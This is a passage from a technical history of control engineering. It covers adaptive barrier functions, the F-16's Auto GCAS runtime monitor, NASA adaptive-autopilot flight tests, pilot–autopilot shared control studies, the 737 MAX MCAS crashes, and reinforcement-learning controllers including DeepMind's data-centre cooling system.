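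Adaptive barrier functions address the problem by tying the safety condition to what the algorithm has learned. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) proved safety under one form of parametric uncertainty and left for future work the use of data to make the safe region less conservative. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions* (2022), Lopez and Slotine construct a family of barrier functions that covers all possible models. The adaptation law selects one as if the current model estimate were correct, and the algorithm adjusts the adaptation rate during operation to preserve the safety guarantee.

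Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, calculate guaranteed bounds on the estimation error and tighten the safety condition to allow for them. With this method, the vehicle's monitor would at first act at 50 metres, then at 33 metres once the data had established that the braking was at least 6 m/s².

The braking figure is hard to learn safely. A vehicle cruising at a steady speed produces no data about its brakes, and light braking on a wet road doesn't show how much grip is left. The guarantee in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* does not require persistent excitation. In simulations of a car, a robot and a drone, the method recovered performance lost with robust designs.

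These methods also assume the form of the equations is right. If the brakes took half a second to respond, the vehicle would need another 10 metres at 20 metres per second, and no single value of a would account for the delay at every speed. The designer still has to add a margin for such errors. If the monitor took its braking figure from the adaptive controller it was supervising, a single bad estimate could make both fail.

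### Auto GCAS

The best-documented runtime monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, which the Air Force Research Laboratory developed with Lockheed Martin and NASA. It protects against crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after blacking out or becoming disoriented. These crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the laboratory's article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

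According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, Auto GCAS uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path, with a buffer added, meets the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

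The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. A system that calculated the best escape for each situation might sometimes do better, but engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots know it from their training.

Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It also checks its inputs, because a failed navigation sensor could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

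The requirement not to interfere came from concern that pilots would turn the system off. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make them do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from their responses that an intervention would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

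This rule leaves little room for error in the model, so the system depends heavily on an accurate terrain map and an accurate prediction of the pull-up. Pilots can choose a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives them less protection. They can also turn the system off, and having that option made them trust it more.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic "pull up" warning sounded, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times for him to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system almost certainly saved him, because an unconscious pilot could not have responded to any warning.

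According to Air Combat Command, tests that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The system entered F-16 service in 2014, and the May 2016 recovery was its fourth reported save. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that it saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. It has also flown on the F-35 since 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician in New Mexico servicing the F-16 version in March 2026.

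The number of saves is good evidence that the system works, but calculating its success rate would also require the number of crashes it failed to prevent and the number of flights on which pilots had turned it off. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths of this type, but that figure describes its capability rather than its record in service.

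### Monitors for learned controllers

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, and the controller it monitors is a person. Engineers would like to use the same arrangement with neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training and is very hard to check in advance. A monitor could let them use a network that they cannot fully verify. (How engineers train such controllers and how regulators approve them is a separate matter.)

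The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, already runs controllers that nobody has inspected. People anywhere can submit programs for its small wheeled robots, and a barrier filter prevents collisions, so the staff do not have to check each program. This is a favourable case, because cameras track every robot and the robots' motion is simple enough for engineers to work out the safe region beforehand.

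*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports tests with deep neural networks on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep upright, and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The monitor watched the state of the system, the behaviour of the networks, or both, and switched to a simpler controller when necessary. The design also keeps the networks from taking memory and processing time that the safety software needs, because a delayed monitor may act too late. The tests support using a fallback for learned controllers, though a rover's mistake is much less serious than an aircraft's.

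A larger trial took place at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly by itself. In these tests, however, a human pilot flew it and deliberately tried to break the limits. The monitor, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

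u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive

Here h is the smallest margin the aircraft would have during a simulated backup manoeuvre, and β sets how late the blending begins. Far from any limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot has control. At the edge of the safe region, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, so the two commands cannot cancel each other there.

The aircraft stayed within its permitted airspace and between its altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, but it exceeded its g limits by fractions of a g. This was a mild case of the braking problem, because the model treated the aircraft's response to a g command as a simple lag and the real response was more complicated. Guardrails also intervened fairly far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. Singletary and colleagues could have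 reduced the bobbing by taking more control from the pilot, but chose not to.

The flights show that this kind of monitor can work on a full-size jet with an uncooperative pilot, but they provide only indirect evidence about learned controllers. The mathematics sets few conditions on the source of the commands, but a neural network might take the aircraft into situations that a human pilot would not, where the simplified model might be less accurate.

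### What to leave to a monitor

A monitor is better than a person at watching for a known danger that is rare and develops quickly. A person may get bored after half an hour or neglect the task because of other work. A monitor can also wait until almost the last moment to intervene, which a person could not do reliably, so the main controller can use more of the safe region. Bainbridge recommended an automatic response when there are only seconds to act, and Auto GCAS provides this for one type of failure.

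A monitor cannot determine what counts as dangerous. If a new radio mast is missing from the terrain map, a system that relies on the map will not avoid the mast. An ordinary monitor also cannot detect when its braking figure is wrong, such as on a wet road, where a driver might see the rain and slow down.

Conflicts between limits are also difficult. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for uncrewed aircraft that deals with the most critical danger first. The aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace, and whether that is acceptable depends on why the airspace is closed. Engineers can rank in advance only the dangers they have thought of.

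The monitor can fail, and so can a second monitor added to check it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against using a monitor if a simple controller would meet the requirements or if engineers can test the main controller exhaustively. Otherwise, they suggest adding separate checks for failed sensors and for situations where a sudden manoeuvre would be unsafe. A human supervisor may also be allowed to turn the monitor off, change its sensitivity or start the recovery by hand.

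## Pilots supervising adaptive autopilots, 2003 to 2026

A pilot who flies through an adaptive autopilot adds a second higher loop to the one already inside the autopilot. When the aircraft starts to respond differently, the pilot changes how hard and how early to move the stick, and the autopilot may be changing its gains in response to the same error at the same time.

*Adaptive Manual Control* (van Ham, 2021) reviews research in which people took two to five seconds to adapt fully to a sudden change in the system they were controlling. They detected the change, identified the system's new behaviour and then modified their own. In van Ham's experiment, six people tracked a moving pitch target in a simulator and pressed a button when they noticed a change. Only 1 per cent of the button presses agreed with an older theory, which set fixed limits on the error beyond which people should notice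 a change. A threshold of about four times each signal's normal standard deviation gave more realistic results.

The crossover model, a simple description of a pilot who has settled into a task, shows how the two loops can conflict. Pilots adjust their control so that pilot and aircraft together behave roughly like

ω_c e^(−τs)/s

where τ is the total delay and ω_c measures how strongly the pilot corrects errors. This loop is stable only if ω_c × τ is below π/2. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, ω_c must stay below 5.2 radians per second. Suppose the pilot normally works at 3, and damage halves the effect of the tail, so ω_c drops to 1.5. The pilot can restore it by doubling the stick movements, and the autopilot can restore it by doubling its gain. If both do so, ω_c rises to 6 and the aircraft begins to swing. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, though here the pilot's correction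 would have been right without the autopilot's.

### A frozen tail on an F-15

In early 2006 NASA had two test pilots fly a heavily modified F-15 with an adaptive controller. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes the design. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft follow a reference model, and small neural networks for pitch, roll and yaw added corrections. Each correction was a weighted sum of measured signals, and an adaptation law changed the weights when errors persisted. The designers included a dead zone, e-modification and limits on the weights, which were among the repairs from the 1980s.

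To simulate damage, the engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail. Pulling the stick then produced half the usual pitching moment, and the aircraft rolled more than it pitched. The pilots flew in formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory. The table gives their ratings for holding position precisely.

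| Condition | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 2 | 2 |
| Tail frozen at its normal position | 5, then 3 on a later date | 4 |
| The same, with adaptation | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Tail frozen 2 degrees away | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with adaptation | 2 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| Tail frozen 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 |
| The same, with adaptation | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The engineers had expected the failure to leave plenty of room for improvement, but the pilots learned to fly the damaged aircraft without help. They unconsciously moved the stick diagonally, which cancelled much of the unwanted roll and also made the pitch and roll rates rise and fall together. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes thought this could have affected the weights, and the theory of persistent excitation suggests why: the effects of signals that always move together can't be told apart.

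On one of Pilot A's flights, adaptation made the pitch response quicker and reduced the unwanted roll by about 30 per cent. But Pilot B experienced a roll oscillation on two flights. The engineers traced it mainly to a weight that fed roll signals into the pitch network. This weight reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. In their linear model, a larger weight in the roll network corrected the distortion with no apparent drawback.

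The adaptation law never made that correction because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation. The designers had set the dead zone at 120 per cent of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. In formation flight, even smaller errors troubled the pilot.

### Simpler controllers on an F/A-18

After a workshop in 2009, NASA tested simpler adaptive controllers, partly because they should be easier to verify. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three of them with a non-adaptive controller on a modified F/A-18. The simplest had essentially one adjustable parameter each for pitch and roll. A normalised version slowed adaptation during large movements and damped changes in the parameters. The most complex version also estimated disturbances.

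The engineers simulated an 80 per cent loss of pitch damping and a change in roll damping large enough to reverse its sign, so that a roll would reinforce itself. All three adaptive controllers reduced tracking errors and made it easier to bring the damaged aircraft into position, but their effect on holding it there was less consistent.

The disturbance-estimating controller restored satisfactory ratings for precise tracking after the roll failure, but it made the healthy aircraft worse to fly. Pilot A gave it a 5 for moving quickly onto a target, although its tracking error was only slightly larger than the non-adaptive controller's. The disturbance estimate acted directly on the pilot's pitch commands and oscillated during aggressive manoeuvres, so the same stick movement could produce different responses from one moment to the next.

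A small tracking error did not guarantee a good rating with a damaged aircraft either. After the pitch failure, the normalised controller brought Pilot A's tracking error back to about its healthy level, but Pilot A rated the handling 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft. Pilots have to predict what their next movement will do, and an average error does not measure how well they can do so.

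The most serious oscillation occurred with the normalised controller after the roll failure. Its adaptation law multiplied the roll error by the roll rate. Air swirling off the lead aircraft's wingtip pushed steadily on the F/A-18, so the error kept the same sign. The parameter moved up or down depending on which way the aircraft was rolling, whether or not the change was needed. Within a few seconds it went from the value that cancelled the failure to the negative of that value, which doubled the failure's effect. Hanson and colleagues proposed filtering out steady signals before they reached the adaptation law. The simplest controller gave a small improvement in both failures and showed no significant side effects.

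In late 2013 the same aircraft imitated NASA's Space Launch System rocket and ran its control software. An adaptive gain multiplied the output of the rocket's conventional controller by between 0.5 and 2. Tracking errors raised the gain, while oscillation in a chosen frequency band lowered it, much as in the MH-96. The rocket's gain also tended to return to 1, which the MH-96's did not.

NASA was considering whether to let astronauts steer a rocket by hand and, if so, whether to leave adaptation on. Hanson, Miller and colleagues warned in *Launch Vehicle Manual Steering with Adaptive Augmenting Control* that the pilot and the software might both change the gain in response to the same error. Two pilots therefore flew 25 trajectories by hand, with and without adaptation.

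The pilots' learning complicated the comparison. With a normal rocket and no adaptation, Pilot A at first reported growing oscillations, but by the end of the flight only undesirable motions. The pilot had learned to set a steady pitch rate and stop trying to correct every error. The engineers flew the adaptive and non-adaptive versions of each case back to back, which reduces the effect of learning but, with two pilots, doesn't remove it.

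Another remedy is to tell the pilot when the controller is changing. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* describes a device that reduces oscillation by adjusting the effect of stick movements. The device also applies a force to the stick to signal that it is active, a cue that Michael Adams lacked in the X-15-3.

### Stability with a person outside the adaptive loop

The Lyapunov proof for the motor treated the command as an external input. When a person watches the motor and chooses the command, it depends on what the motor has just done. *Modeling, Control and Human-In-The-Loop Stability Analysis of an Elastic Quadrotor* (2020) explains why the usual proof is then incomplete. The proof shows that the plant stays close to the reference model, but a person's commands can make the model's output grow without limit, and the adaptive controller will then make the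 plant follow it.

Suppose the motor has the reference model 3/(s + 3). After a delay of τ seconds, a person sets the command to K times the gap between a target speed and the measured speed. The measured speed y equals the reference model's output y_m plus the tracking error e, and the Lyapunov function still keeps e bounded. The person and the reference model therefore form a linear loop in which e acts as a bounded disturbance. That loop is stable if every solution of

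s + 3 + 3K e^(−τs) = 0

has a negative real part. In that case y_m and the person's commands stay bounded, and the earlier argument again shows that e tends to zero. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, established a limit of this kind for a general class of linear human models with a delay. It depends on the parameters of the person and the reference model.

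| Person's delay (s) | Reference model | Highest stable K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3/(s + 3) | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3/(s + 3) | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 10/(s + 10) | 1.1 |

In this example, a faster reference model makes the loop easier to destabilise because it passes on more of each oscillation. But if the person changes the command at a rate of K times the error, the same change of reference model raises the stability limit from 2.4 to 2.7. A designer therefore has to choose a reference model that suits both the person and the plant.

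The condition assumes that the person's gain and delay are fixed, which is least realistic just after a failure. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) instead represents the pilot as a model reference adaptive controller, and the model's responses resembled those of people in experiments. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) adds the pilot's delay and puts this kind of model around an adaptive controller, which is closer to the NASA flights, where both the pilot and the controller were adapting. The simple argument for the motor also leaves out its hidden dynamics.

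### Taking over after a failure

One way to keep a pilot and an autopilot from adapting against each other is to let only one of them control the aircraft at a time, but it is difficult to decide when to switch. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy tested a rule for this in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2020), based on "capacity for maneuver", the amount of control an actuator has left before it reaches its limit. If a tail surface can move 20 degrees and is already at 15, a quarter of its capacity remains.

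Under their rule, a pilot takes over when this capacity starts changing at an unusual rate. The trigger is a difference of three standard deviations, after smoothing, between the current rate of change and the average in normal flight.

Fifteen people, including an airline pilot, tried to keep a ball inside a moving circle on a laptop screen. The ball represented the aircraft's nose. An autopilot with fixed gains controlled it until a simulated failure changed the aircraft from

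1/[s(s + 10)] to e^(−0.2s)/[s(s + 5)(s + 10)]

which added a delay and a further lag. A sound told the person to take over with a joystick. Eraslan and colleagues varied when the sound came.

| Alert | Sound after failure (s) | Person in control after failure (s) | Mean tracking error | Roughness of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (autopilot alone) | – | – | 478 | – |
| Late | 5.5 | 6.6 | 383 | 216 |
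| Immediate | 0 | 1.0 | 354 | 82 |
| Based on remaining capacity | 1.1 | 2.1 | 348 | 26 |

People did better than the fixed autopilot no matter when they took over. The difference between 354 and 348 is small compared with each figure's standard error of about 15. The difference in roughness between the immediate and capacity-based alerts is much clearer, and suggests that the best moment to take over may come slightly after the failure. Perhaps people who took over after two seconds had seen enough of the new behaviour to respond sensibly, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

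The roughness measure is the increase in tracking error from the ten seconds before the failure to the ten seconds after it. With the late alert, the failing autopilot was still in control for two thirds of the later period. Much of the score of 216 may therefore reflect the autopilot's errors before the transfer.

Three people were also tested with a milder failure. Mean tracking error was 408 for the autopilot alone, 259 with a late alert, 236 with an immediate one and 218 with the capacity-based one. Roughness scores for the three alerts, in the same order, were 196, 209 and 203. With so few people, the results do not show a clear difference between the alerts.

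In the severe failure, the autopilot kept more capacity in reserve than any of the people did because it wasn't using its actuators effectively, so remaining capacity alone is not a measure of good control. Eraslan and colleagues calculated the trigger time in advance and played the sound then, so the people did not judge the capacity themselves. The experiment therefore tests whether that is a good time to take over, but not whether a pilot would recognise it.

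### Adjusting the autopilot's limit

In the other experiment, an adaptive autopilot controlled a simulated F-16 throughout. Ten people who had taken part in the earlier experiment used a lever to adjust one of the autopilot's parameters, μ.

Let v be the control action that the adaptation law calls for, and let L be a soft limit at 75 per cent of what the actuator can deliver. The autopilot applies

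u = v when v is at or below L

u = (v + μL)/(1 + μ) when v is above L

and does the same with the signs reversed for negative actions. If the actuator's limit is 3, then L is 2.25. Suppose the adaptation law calls for 3.75. With μ at 1, the autopilot applies 3, which leaves no capacity. With μ at 4 it applies 2.55, and with μ at 20 it applies 2.32, leaving 23 per cent of the capacity for whatever happens next.

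When the autopilot holds back control, the aircraft can't follow its original command as closely, so the autopilot also relaxes the reference model. Otherwise, the adaptation law would treat the actuator limit as an error that stronger control could remove. A higher μ preserves more capacity but relaxes the command further, and the pilot has to choose the balance.

The participants faced two failures in succession. The first left the control surfaces with 20 per cent of their normal effect, and the second left them with 15 per cent. Eraslan and colleagues compared the results with those of three autopilots that worked alone. The error columns show how much each error increased after the first failure. Capacity is relative to the desired reserve.

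| Method | Increase in altitude error | Increase in speed error | Capacity | Relaxation of command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's μ and an estimate of severity | 0.0036 | 0.0135 | 1.21 | 0.25% |
| Person's μ only | 0.0051 | 0.0152 | 1.16 | 0.25% |
| Adaptive autopilot without μ | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.92 | Not applicable |
| Adaptive autopilot with μ fixed at 50 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 3.4% |
| Optimal controller | 160.8 | 13.8 | 0.84 | Not applicable |

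The settings people chose gave by far the smallest errors, but the comparison overstates their advantage. The adaptive autopilot without μ and the optimal controller had altitude errors of 24.1 before anything failed, against 0.006 for the other versions, so they must have differed in more than the lack of human help. The autopilot with a fixed μ is a fairer comparison because it started with the same errors as the versions that people adjusted. However, its μ of 50 was far outside the range of 1 to 20 that people could choose. A fixed value of 5 or 10 might have done nearly as well as a person, but the experiment did not test one.

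Participants also had a lot of help. A sound and a coloured line signalled each failure, and the colour showed how severe it was. During training, the experimenters had told them the best μ for each severity. Software could have chosen μ from a short table, at least for single failures. Participants needed more judgement when failures occurred together, because the values for single failures no longer worked.

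The computer, not the people, supplied the severity estimates, with a deliberate error of 0.2, at least as large as the true values of 0.20 and 0.15. To find out how people would have done without the estimates, Eraslan and colleagues reran the simulation with the same settings of μ. The lower errors in the top row show that even a rough estimate can help the autopilot, but they do not show that a pilot could provide one.

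The participants used a laptop and an ordinary joystick, and most were students. Eraslan and colleagues called for larger studies with more experienced pilots and realistic simulators. They did not compare taking over with adjusting μ, and the two experiments used different aircraft models and failures, so the scores can't be used to tell which is better. In *Safe shared control between pilots and autopilots in the face of anomalies* (2023), they returned to both schemes and argued that designers must work out which tasks the person and the automation will each do, and when.

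The wider literature has a similar gap. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) distinguish trading control, where person and machine take turns, from sharing it, where both act together. They consider trading suitable when the person has enough time to get back into the task. Like many researchers, they hoped that sharing would avoid the problems of sudden handovers, but they acknowledged that solid evidence was lacking, partly because researchers had usually compared shared control with manual control.

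### Misjudging the supervisor

A supervisor's job may be much harder in a real failure than when announcements are clear. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not adapt. Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault within seconds and switch off the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to this fault along with the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off, and it had left MCAS out of pilots' instructions.

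On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor caused MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim software, to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew countered these movements more than 20 times, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 switched off the motor that trims the tail, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

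Even a reliable automated pilot can make its supervisor less ready to step in. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (2024), people worked with an automated pilot on simulated surveillance missions. One version followed waypoints and needed a person to steer it away from dangerous ships, while a more capable version avoided them on its own. The capable version was safer and more predictable. But under a heavy workload, 44.4 per cent of the people using it answered a question about the situation correctly, compared with 70.3 per cent of those using the simpler version.

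The researchers recommended an automated pilot that adapts to keep people engaged. It would need a reliable sign that someone was losing track of the situation, and the 2025 air traffic control study suggests that such signs are hard to find.

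## Learned controllers and the rules on learning in service, 2016 to 2026

The adaptive controllers on NASA's F-15 and F/A-18 learned in flight from the aircraft they were controlling. Most neural-network controllers now learn beforehand, in a simulator. They are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and changes its rule for choosing actions to increase the reward. Researchers call this rule a policy, and a policy that drives a plant is a controller.

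*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* traces close ties between the two fields to the early 1990s, citing a 1992 paper titled "Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control". Matni and colleagues note that a self-tuning regulator, like reinforcement learning, starts with a rough controller, collects data and refines the controller. The main difference is where the data come from. According to Vernade and colleagues, reinforcement learning developed around simulators that allow millions of trials, often without safety limits, while adaptive control developed for physical plants, which a bad trial can damage. Common reinforcement learning algorithms have no proof of stability and may violate safety limits while they learn, which does no damage in a simulator.

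Suppose a network learns to control the motor in a simulator that draws a new value of b, between 1 and 4, for every trial. If the network receives only the command and the present speed, it has to find one compromise for all the motors, much like a fixed robust controller. It can do better if it also receives the voltages and speeds of the past half second. After half a second at 1 volt from rest, the speed is about 0.3 when b is 1 and 1.2 when b is 4, so the recent data distinguish the motors, and training rewards the network for controlling them differently.

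The network appears to adapt in service, although all its learning ended in the simulator. If the motor has been standing still at zero volts, the recent data contain no information about b. If b is really 7, the training does not guarantee how the network will behave.

### Three things called adaptation

Papers on learned controllers use the word "adaptation" for three different arrangements:

- Retraining in service changes the network's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, while the plant is running.
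- A fixed network with a memory keeps the same weights, but infers the plant's properties from recent measurements and acts accordingly.
- An adaptive layer is a conventional adaptive controller that engineers place between a fixed network and the plant.

Rapid motor adaptation, a method for walking robots, uses a fixed network with a memory. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot's controller over 1.2 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 139 days of walking. The simulator varied 17 numbers describing conditions such as friction, payload and motor strength. During this training, the controller received those conditions compressed to eight numbers. A real robot has no access to the true conditions, so a second network then learned to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands.

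On the robot, the second network updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second, so a slower loop runs above a faster one, as in classical adaptive control. Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation, under conditions that changed more often and ranged slightly more widely than in training.

| Controller | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true summary | 76.2 |
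| Policy with the estimated summary | 73.5 |
| One policy trained for all conditions, without an estimate | 62.4 |
| Policy with a separate estimate of each physical quantity | 56.5 |
| The same policy as in the second row, with the estimator off | 52.1 |

The drop from 73.5 to 52.1 per cent overstates the value of adapting, because that policy had learned to depend on the estimate. The policy trained without an estimate, which reached 62.4 per cent, is a fairer comparison. Estimating each quantity separately worked worse, perhaps because different combinations of friction, load and motor strength can produce the same movement. The summary only has to distinguish conditions that require different actions, just as the motor could track its command even with the wrong parameters.

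The real robot weighed 12 kilograms and could carry another 12 with a high success rate, although the training had only included loads of up to 6 kilograms. It crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. The indoor comparisons used only five trials of each task, so they support the general result better than the exact percentages.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, did something similar for quadrotors, small aircraft with four propellers. They trained a separate policy for each of 1,000 simulated quadrotors, then trained one small network to imitate them all. The network has 2,084 parameters and flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one of these, its typical tracking error was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained for that aircraft alone. A linear formula applied to the network's memory gave a good estimate of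 the aircraft's thrust-to-weight ratio, although nobody had trained the network to estimate it.

Some of the real aircraft bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues suspected that a delay in the velocity measurement was the cause, and adding a delay of 10 to 30 milliseconds to the simulation reproduced the bobbing. Their training had left this delay out, so it acted like the motor's hidden factor. In another simulator, the network flew an aircraft with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, although the highest in training was 5. The aircraft stayed stable, but its height was substantially off.

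A fixed policy trained to handle every possible disturbance can also perform poorly. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a policy oscillated so badly that the researchers did not fly it with the heavier payloads. With a policy that assumed a constant mass, the quadrotor sagged under the extra weight. The adaptive controller, which used a learned estimate of the disturbance, did better than both.

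### Retraining in flight

A fixed network can respond only in ways that it learned in training. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) instead updated a quadrotor policy's weights every five seconds during flight. Every three seconds, they trained a separate set of networks to predict the difference between the measured acceleration and a simple model's prediction. They then trained the policy for about 1.5 seconds in a simulator that included this correction, and the new weights replaced the old ones. The trial and error still took place in the simulator, which flight data kept accurate.

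The table gives the average hovering error, in metres, in simulated tests. The fixed network had trained on disturbances of up to 1 metre per second squared along each axis. The small disturbance was 0.5 metres per second squared and the large one was 2.

| Controller | No disturbance | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy without retraining | 0.128 | 0.328 | 1.228 |
| Predictive controller with an adaptive disturbance estimate | 0.091 | 0.134 | 0.552 |
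| Fixed network with an adaptive disturbance estimate | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| The policy retrained every five seconds | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.105 |

Inside its training range, the fixed network performed as well as the retrained one. When flying in a circle, it did better without a disturbance (0.058 metres against 0.167) but crashed under a large one. Retraining therefore seems worthwhile mainly when designers cannot foresee the range of conditions. In real flights, Pan and colleagues made a small quadrotor 37 per cent heavier and aimed a fan at it, and the policy compensated within two or three updates. The training ran on a powerful computer on the ground.

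The main simulated tests lasted 30 to 60 seconds, whereas the slow drift in the Rohrs example took 13 minutes to cause failure. The method learned only from the last two to five seconds of flight, and a long, quiet hover might give it little to learn from. That situation led to bursting in older self-tuners. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the policy determines which data the quadrotor collects and that those data determine the next policy, so errors in the learned correction can affect both. They propose that the policy explore deliberately, much as in dual control.

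*Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a less drastic version, in which a predictive controller uses a neural model of the aircraft that is updated with flight data. A quadrotor carrying a payload that raised its mass by 35 per cent returned to its target height in about seven seconds with the updates, but stayed below that height without them.

### An adaptive layer under a fixed policy

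Vernade and colleagues kept the learned policy unchanged and put an adaptive controller beneath it. Their plant was Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. After the policy had learned to run, they halved the damping in every joint, as fresh lubrication might, and the policy's performance fell sharply. The same sequence of joint angles would still have made the robot run, but the policy's torques no longer produced it.

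They therefore had the policy choose joint angles and used a simple controller to produce the torques. If a joint has damping c and the controller adds a torque of k times the joint's speed, the effective damping is c − k. If the joint's damping then falls from c to c/2, setting k to −c/2 restores the effective damping to c. The adaptation law has to find only k for each joint. With adaptation the robot ran well again, while the same arrangement with a fixed k did only slightly better than the original policy.

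This was a favourable case, because the designers knew that the damping would change and adapted nothing else. They also had to use a very low adaptation rate and limit the gain. They had to replace the usual tracking error with the one-step prediction error, because the feet hitting the ground made the reference model's longer predictions useless. The usual stability proof doesn't cover these changes.

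### Cooling Google's data centres

A cooling plant changes much more slowly than a quadrotor, so people have more time to check a learned controller's decisions. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that only gave recommendations. Neural networks learned from past sensor data to predict the building's energy efficiency, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would stay within operating limits. In a test on a live data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent.

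The operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out and asked whether the system could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting system. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors, predicts the effects of many possible actions and chooses the one that should use the least energy within its limits. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system moved from level 4, where the computer suggests an action, to at least level 7, where it acts without approval.

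The designers listed eight safeguards:

- The program discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence.
- It checks the chosen action against limits that the operators set, and the local control system checks it again.
- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the limits.
- A violation makes the plant switch to a neutral state.
- Transfers of control are gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
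- The cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication.
- Conventional rules are ready to take over as a backup.
- The operators can override the program at any time.

The operators no longer approved each action, but they kept control of the limits. The designers made these limits narrower than necessary, giving up some savings for safety.

Savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent after nine months, as the system collected more data. Google and DeepMind measured these savings against the plant's past performance, so other changes at the sites may have contributed. The 40 per cent saving in 2016 came from a different comparison, between periods with the recommendations switched on and off, so the higher figure does not show that advice worked better than direct control.

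### Retraining every day

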